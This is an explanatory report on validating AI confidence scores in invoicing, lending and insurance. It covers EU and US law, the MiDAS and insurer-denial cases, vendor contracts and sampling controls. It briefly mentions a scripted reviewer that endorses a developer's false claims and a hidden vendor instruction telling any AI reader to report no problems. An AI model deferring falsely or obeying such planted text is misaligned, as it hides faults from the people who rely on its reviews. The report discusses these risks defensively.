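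The study tested this scoring method on six versions of an invented credit scorecard containing five faults. Automatic tests reported three of the faults. In one of the other two, the developer's note described calibration as acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when the model had predicted 20. Five simple scripts then simulated different reviewers.

| Scripted reviewer | Faults found, of 5 | Faults the tests had missed, of 2 | Other mistakes |
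|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats the test results | 3 | 0 | None |
| Escalates everything | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms from 14 harmless differences |
| Believes the developer | 3 | 0 | Endorsed all 3 false statements |

An ordinary count gives the last four reviewers the same result, although none found anything new and three did some harm. The study then added a calibration check for each group of borrowers to the automatic tests. The script that repeated test results now reported four faults, although the script itself had not changed. The invoice company should likewise add a check to its automatic tests whenever a reviewer discovers something useful. If an agent notices that scores are too high for one supplier, a routine check of every supplier will catch the next case with less work.

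No AI agent took part in the study, and its author designed the faults, scripts and scoring rules, so it tests a way of measuring agents and does not measure how good they are. Earlier versions of the evaluation passed all their own checks despite nine defects, one of which left missing or invalid answers out of the miss rate.

Cost may determine whether smaller organizations can use an agent for validation. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's example, the agent costs $100,000 plus $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour. To break even, the agent has to save more than 67 hours per validation if the organization does 10 of them, or 14 hours if it does 50. A company with one invoice system would struggle to recover the fixed cost. It would also have to protect the agent from instructions hidden in a vendor's documents, such as one for any AI reader to report no problems.

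### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A German case tested whether Article 22 can apply to a company that produces a score somebody else uses.

SCHUFA, a credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose what went into the score and how much each item counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

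The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

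Under a narrower reading, in which only the lender made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA. She could not have got it from the lender either, because a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

Under the ruling, Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, and the person does not have to object first. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

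Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of how banks used it. A score that lenders regularly overruled might therefore fall outside Article 22, even if the agency calculated it in the same way.

### Does the ruling reach confidence scores?

The score in *OQ v Land Hessen* was about a person, whereas a confidence score is about an AI's output. Suppose a lender's AI recommends approving or refusing each loan and states its confidence. The software carries out recommendations with a confidence of 0.9 or more, and a loan officer decides the rest.

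If the software refuses an applicant at 0.95 confidence, Article 22 applies even without the SCHUFA ruling, because no person took part in the refusal. The GDPR gives automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The confidence score alone is harder to call a decision, because a score of 0.95 can accompany an approval or a refusal. It determines whether a person reviews the case, but not what happens to the applicant. The recommendation and the score together are most naturally read as the decision.

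The ruling could matter more below the threshold. The lender may say that a person decides these cases, but if the officers see the AI's recommendation and follow it 98% of the time, it plays much the same role as SCHUFA's scores did. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes EU regulators' guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review".

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the officers' review is token, since the AI may be right 98% of the time. The lender could test the review by slipping known errors into the officers' queue and counting how many they catch. If the officers miss most of the errors, the lender would struggle to argue that they decide anything.

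Low confidence can also harm someone directly. Suppose a delivery platform uses AI to check couriers' photos against their identity documents, and blocks a courier's account whenever the AI's confidence in the match is below 0.9. An employee reviews the case three days later. The courier loses three days' income because of the score alone, so this score is much closer to SCHUFA's.

A recent fine suggests that even a temporary block can be serious enough to be penalized. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers whom Uber suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. The case covered both temporary and permanent deactivations, and drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.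 The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, and 171 French drivers had complained. The authority's deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, so no court has issued a final ruling. Neither account mentions a confidence score.

The invoice company faces less risk under the GDPR, which protects people, because most of its suppliers are companies. A freelance translator would have GDPR rights, but a payment delayed a few days so a clerk could check it probably isn't a "similarly significant" effect. A freelancer who waited months for each payment because the AI could never read their invoices would have a better argument.

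### What the person can ask for

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator rejected a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Rijo reports that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it considers something a trade secret, it must put that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

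Self-reported confidence is awkward to explain in this way. The lender can say that the AI read a payslip, gave its reading a score of 0.94, and sent no case above 0.9 to an officer. The lender can't say why the score was 0.94 and not 0.84, because the model generated the number as text. It could instead report how often readings with that score were right in its own tests, and show the applicant the income figure the AI extracted. The income figure is probably more useful, because an applicant can see at once that $2,400 should have been $4,200.

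Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including Article 22, in its Digital Omnibus package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. The existing article applies until they agree on a final text.

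Rijo reports that since February 2026, UK law has generally permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve especially sensitive data such as health records.

### The EU AI Act's later dates

The EU AI Act adds duties for uses that it classes as high-risk, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy, but reading invoices isn't on the list. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For high-risk AI in certain products covered by EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

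When the duties start, the supplier of a high-risk system will have to make it appropriately accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions. A lender will still need to test how many errors to expect above its own confidence threshold, because accuracy over all cases doesn't measure that.

The Act also requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, not relying on it too much, overriding it and stopping it. The lender must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. These rules don't require a person to approve every output, so a lender could meet the AI Act's rules on oversight and still break Article 22 by refusing loans automatically without a valid exception.

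Two other changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) affect confidence scores. Organizations must take measures to help staff who use AI learn about it, but they no longer have to ensure that those staff understand it well enough. The amendment also lets more organizations process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender could use this provision, under strict safeguards, to check whether its threshold sends one ethnic group to review more often.

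### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives people who are refused credit a narrower but more specific right. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify the applicant, usually within 30 days, and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough under Regulation B.

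A lender therefore can't give "AI confidence below 0.9" as its reason for refusing an application. If it refused because it couldn't verify the applicant's income, it should say so, but only if it really tried to verify it. When an AI can't read a blurred payslip, asking for a better copy would be fairer and more accurate than refusing.

If the AI misreads an applicant's income but gives the reading a confidence score of 0.96, the notice may truthfully say that the lender considered the income too low. The applicant could easily accept this without learning which figure the lender used. Including the figure in the notice would let applicants catch some of the errors that received high scores.

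The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms still have to give specific reasons. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in force before relying on it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. SR 26-2 remains the main federal guidance on bank models, but it does not cover generative AI.

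Failing to explain a decision can do harm even when the decision was lawful. Customers complained that the Apple Card gave men much higher credit limits than their wives. An investigation found no unlawful discrimination, but Flanagan and colleagues report that poor customer service and the bank's initial failure to explain its decisions damaged trust.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared workers' records with employers' records, sent out questionnaires when the two did not match, and could issue a fraud finding without any employee reviewing the case. People flagged for fraud then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state seized tax refunds and wages to collect the money.

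The state later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made entirely on its own up to August 2015, and 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the employees helped. But the 44% error rate shows that findings can often be wrong even when a person is involved.

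Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the people affected could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to settle the class action. The settlement did not establish the facts of the case, but the error rates come from the state's own review.

Public accounts of MiDAS describe matching rules and questionnaires but no confidence score. Adding one might not have helped, because a score could correctly indicate near-certainty that two records differ even when the difference came from an employer's typing error. A confidence score is useful only if it estimates the chance that the final decision is right, which here would have been the chance that the person had lied.

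### The UnitedHealth and Cigna lawsuits

Lawsuits against the health insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna allege that they used AI models to deny claims without proper human review. Flanagan and colleagues mention reviews that allegedly took as little as 1.2 seconds per claim, a figure from reporting on Cigna by the news organization ProPublica. Both companies dispute the allegations.

The UnitedHealth case, filed in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying for care too early. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue.

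The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has an error rate of over 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, appeals often succeed, but we can't tell from them how many of the other denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth could settle the question by having independent doctors review a random sample of all denials.

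Cigna's PxDx system checks whether a test or procedure matches a list of diagnoses for which the company will pay. The plaintiffs in a California case filed in July 2023 allege that doctors then signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software that speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

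Neither ruling established whether the allegations are true, and both lawsuits may have progressed since. Public descriptions of the tools do not mention a confidence score. nH Predict estimates a length of stay, and PxDx looks for a match. The lawsuits are relevant because the plaintiffs mainly object to what happened after the software produced its result. A company that sends low-scoring cases to reviewers who have seconds for each one could face the same complaint.

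### What a vendor's contract can and can't do

A contract can make a vendor repay some of a company's losses, but it doesn't remove the company's own duties to suppliers, applicants or regulators. Michigan relied on outside contractors for MiDAS, and claimants sued some of them too, but the $20 million settlement was with the state. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

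The SCHUFA case is an exception, because the agency that produced the score became answerable for it. But SCHUFA itself decided how to use people's data to produce the scores it sold to many lenders. A vendor that runs a language model on a customer's documents under the customer's instructions usually has fewer duties under the GDPR, and the customer remains mainly responsible.

According to an American Banker article, vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. The article cites no source, and terms vary. Under such a cap, if the invoice company pays its vendor $300,000 a year and a faulty update sends $3 million to a fraudster, the company could recover at most $300,000 from the vendor. Insurance may not cover the rest. The article reports that since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

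The company will therefore often gain more from terms that help it prevent errors or find them quickly.

| What to ask for | What it allows the company to do |
|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of changes to the model or to how it calculates scores | Test the new version before using it |
| Access to the old version until testing ends | Keep paying invoices in the meantime |
| The right to run its own labeled documents and keep the results | Validate the score independently |
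| A description of the vendor's test data, with results by language and document type | See which invoices the vendor never tested |
| An explanation of how the system produces the score | Answer questions from auditors, regulators and the people affected |
| Access for auditors, or a recent independent audit report | Check the vendor's claims |
| Prompt notice of faults, with the dates affected | Find the payments that a faulty version approved |

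Companies can easily overlook the need to explain a confidence score. A company that buys one without asking how it works may be no better able to explain it than the lender that refused OQ a loan.

A small customer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and even insurers can struggle to negotiate testing rights and notice of updates. If the vendor won't promise notice, the company can check for changes daily and limit the size of the payments it makes without review. It should also list the missing terms in the approval record, so that whoever approves the threshold knowingly accepts the risk.

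## How much control does each use need?

The right amount of control depends mainly on how much harm a confident error can do and whether anyone can undo it in time. A score used to choose which model answers a question needs only a short test and a small audit. A company can use a score to approve insurance claims or loans without review, but should never deny one on the score alone.

Others would require more control or less. Some people want banks to validate confidence scores as they validate credit models, while others worry more that validation delays useful systems.

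### Four answers

The argument for full validation is that a confidence score that releases a payment does the same job as a credit score with a cut-off, so it should pass the same independent checks. IBM, which sells AI to banks, comes close to this view in *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* (2026). It argues that banks can deploy AI agents successfully if they govern the agents through model risk management, operational risk management and the three lines of defense together. An American Banker article says records management, procurement and legal must also adapt. Applied strictly, full validation would go beyond what US regulators ask of ordinary models. In Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC (2026) and the other agencies chose a risk-based approach, under which an immaterial model gets very light treatment.

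The OCC's framework for examiners lets a bank classify a use by how much harm an error could do, how much power the system has to act, and how much human oversight remains, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. The bank can then decide how carefully to test Jev without first settling whether it counts as generative, and validators can spend their time where errors would do the most harm.

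Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity, propose a way to quantify those consequences in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage can reach, much as banks multiply default probability, loss and exposure. If 1% of the invoice company's 7,000 unreviewed payments are wrong and each error costs $80, the expected harm is $5,600 a day.

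A third view is that a model's stated confidence should not decide anything consequential, because the fault that produces a wrong answer can also produce a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more to every one of its wrong answers on Sánchez's easier document questions. No institution seems to advocate this view. Filcik comes closest among vendors, by stressing that Microsoft's document scores don't come from the language model's own rating. A company that took this view would pay an invoice only after an outside check, such as comparing the bank account with the supplier's record.

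The check should also not depend on the same underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared model exposes every agent built on it to the same fault, and that adding agents doesn't reduce the risk. A second copy of the invoice reader might misread a new layout in the same way as the first.

Stanley makes the best-known argument against heavy validation, that doing without a model is also risky. Stanley's example is Anthropic's Mythos, which can find real software vulnerabilities at machine speed. Attackers are probably using similar tools without waiting for validation, so a bank that can't deploy its own faces more risk with fewer defenses. The OCC's May 2026 risk report gives this argument some support. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the agency warned that AI was increasing the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of cyberattacks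 on financial institutions, but also recognized that banks could use AI to defend themselves.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banking, told the White House science office that a lack of regulatory clarity creates barriers. Long lists of controls can also be a burden. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that the US Treasury's framework for AI in finance has 230 control objectives. Spending two hours on each would take 460 hours for a single system, which makes little sense for one that only decides which model answers a routine question.

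### The OCC's risk tiers

The OCC's framework includes a method for sorting uses into risk tiers and a definition of each tier, and calls both illustrative. Morrison Foerster lists the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use:

- the consequence of the decision, and its impact on customers and finances
- reversibility
- autonomy
- permission scope, meaning what the system can access and do
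- how sensitive the data are
- explainability
- provenance, meaning where the system and its data came from
- interdependencies with other systems.

A use with more serious consequences may need tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better plans for recovering from failures. A bank may also reassess a use after a material change. For example, an invoice reader that gains permission to update suppliers' bank details becomes much more dangerous, even if it reads invoices as well as before.

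Tiers can also create a false sense of safety if each covers too much. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research center at the London School of Economics, gives the example of AAA credit ratings in the early 2000s. Markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, although some of it was ordinary corporate debt and some came from repackaged slices of mortgage securities. "Customer service" could be similarly misleading, since one chat may be about opening hours and the next about money missing from an account.

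### Do scores stay valid between reviews?

Full validation is worth more the longer its results stay valid. The suspected changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found in model services average about one per service every 20 months. Some may have been harmless, but an annual validation of a hosted model could easily be out of date before the next one. The mix of cases can also change, even if the model doesn't.

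Traditional validation before deployment is more practical for a confidence score than Stanley suggests in calling it "nearly impossible" for tools like these. The invoice company can test 300 payments in 15 hours and repeat the test after every update. The evidence supports approvals that expire quickly and audits that continue between them. Both the OCC's approach and a modern version of full validation could include these measures.

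### Can anyone reverse the error?

Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is irreversible and review cannot intercept the action that causes it, monitoring cannot keep the worst losses within a limit, so only prevention works. Their parameters are illustrative, so they don't estimate how often such harm occurs.

A company can often move review ahead of the irreversible step. For example, it can hold large payments until the evening and review them before sending them, which may cost less than improving the confidence score. There is no equivalent for a patient who goes without treatment for three weeks while an appeal is pending, because reversing the denial later pays the bill but doesn't undo the delay.

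### Can the organization afford the labels?

A clerk needs about three minutes to establish what is on an invoice. If an independent doctor needs 30 minutes to decide whether an insurer should have paid a claim, checking 300 denials takes 150 hours, and doctors may disagree about some of them. When a lender refuses a loan, reviewers cannot find out whether the applicant would have repaid. They can establish only whether the AI read the file correctly and whether the lender followed its own policy.

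Labels therefore tend to be most expensive where errors do the most harm. Supporters of outside checks could fairly argue that scores shouldn't be used for such decisions at all, because a company that can't afford to test a score has little reason to trust it.

A ban on self-reported confidence looks harder to justify where labels are easy to get, because a company with good outcome data can judge any score by its errors, whatever its source. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study of automated grading, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities or agreement between runs.

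### How good is the human alternative?

Human review is an imperfect standard, as people who warn against excessive validation rightly point out. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists reading each scan caught a smaller share of cancers than the process guided by an AI score. Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when an employee had played some part. If a company's clerks leave 1% of payments wrong but it requires an AI's error rate to be below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 error-free checks to approve the AI. Holding the AI to the clerks' 1% rate would take about 300, and the AI may already be better than the clerks.

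The cost of delay also needs measuring, but Stanley gives no figures to support his argument about it. The corrected invoice system saves $4,800 a day, so spending 20 working days on validation costs the company $96,000. But launching the uncorrected system 20 days early would cost $560,000 more than full review. Delay costs the company money only if the system works, which the company doesn't know until it has run the test. Cyber defense may be different, because an attacker does damage while the bank is still testing.

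The OCC's approach is the best starting point because it can incorporate the good parts of the others. Low-stakes uses can go ahead quickly, while uses that could do serious harm get independent validation. If that harm can't be reversed, or nobody can afford the labels needed for validation, a person or an outside check has to make the decision.

### Minimum controls for three uses

The numbers, roles and fallbacks in this table are inferences from the cost rule, ordinary sampling arithmetic and the OCC's general principle that control may increase with the consequences of failure. No regulator has set these minimums.

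| | Choosing a cheap or expensive model | Passing a chat to a person | Denying a claim or loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score may do | Choose the model | Keep the chat with the AI or hand it over | Help approve a case, but never deny one alone |
| Testing before use | 200 queries answered by both models | 155 chats above the threshold, with at most 3 wrong | 300 denials from the new process and 300 from the old, plus 100 planted errors |
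| Audit | 0.5% of queries the cheap model keeps | 1% of chats that no person joined | 20% of denials |
| Approval | Team lead | Head of customer service and an independent validator | Senior executive, within limits set by the board, with a validator who can refuse |
| Fallback | Send everything to the expensive model | Staff take the chats or call customers back | People decide every case without the AI's recommendation |

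**Choosing a model.** Suppose the expensive model costs 2 cents more per query, and a bad answer costs the company 20 cents in repeat questions. If the expensive model always fixed the cheap one's mistakes, the threshold would be 1 − 2/20, or 0.90. If it fixes only half of them, the threshold falls to 0.80. The test should therefore measure how often the expensive model is right when the cheap one is wrong. If that happens on 5% of the 200 queries, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is good enough when each mistake costs only 20 cents.

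For the audit, the company can run the sampled queries through the expensive model and have a person review the cases where the two models disagree. This misses errors that both models make, but using only the expensive model would not have prevented those errors either. Ideally, the fallback model comes from another vendor, so that one outage doesn't disable both models.

These light controls apply only when the answer itself does little harm. A router that selects which model reads a medical record before an insurer denies treatment belongs in the last column of the table.

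**Passing a chat to a person.** The company should count a chat as wrong if the AI gave incorrect information or failed to hand over a customer who needed a person. Checking 155 chats takes about 13 hours if each transcript takes five minutes to read. If no more than three are wrong, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such chats are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test about 62% of the time, so a company that expects a rate near 2% should plan a larger sample.

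If the AI handles 2,000 chats a day without a person, a 1% audit covers 20 of them. The company needs about 190 audits to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%, which takes two working weeks at 20 audits a day. It should audit a larger share if it has fewer chats or if some of them concern money.

Customers should be able to reach a person whatever the score is, though this protects them only from errors they notice. Chats about suspected fraud or a risk to someone's safety should go to a person automatically. When an audit finds a wrong answer, the company should contact the customer as well as correct the system.

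**Denying a claim or loan.** The cost rule can fail badly if the company counts only its own losses. If one in 500 people wrongly denied a $5,000 claim successfully appeals, the insurer pays back an average of $10 per wrongful denial. A $40 review would therefore never save it money, even if every denial were wrong. If the insurer counts the patient's $5,000 loss, the confidence threshold for denying a claim without review is 1 − 40/5,000, or 0.992. Someone who does not benefit from lower claims costs should therefore decide which losses count.

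A wrong approval mostly costs the insurer or lender money, although a loan that someone can't repay also harms the borrower. After testing and auditing small, routine cases the way the invoice company does its payments, the insurer or lender can let the score approve them. Every possible denial should go to a person who records an independent decision before seeing the AI's. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR may require some human involvement anyway.

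Before launch, experts should review 300 denials from the new process and 300 from the existing one, without knowing which is which. If about 10% of each group are wrong, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points. The test would reveal a much worse process but could miss a slightly worse one. The company should also plant 100 known errors among the cases reviewers see. If reviewers catch 90, the true catch rate is probably between about 84% and 96%.

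An insurer that denies 50 claims a day would audit ten of them each day. It would need 150 audits, or 15 working days, for an 80% chance of noticing a rise in wrong denials from 5% to 10%. By then, about 38 more people would have been wrongly denied than at the old rate. The insurer should reopen all denials made since the last satisfactory audit and, where it can, keep paying for care already under way until a reviewer has decided the case.
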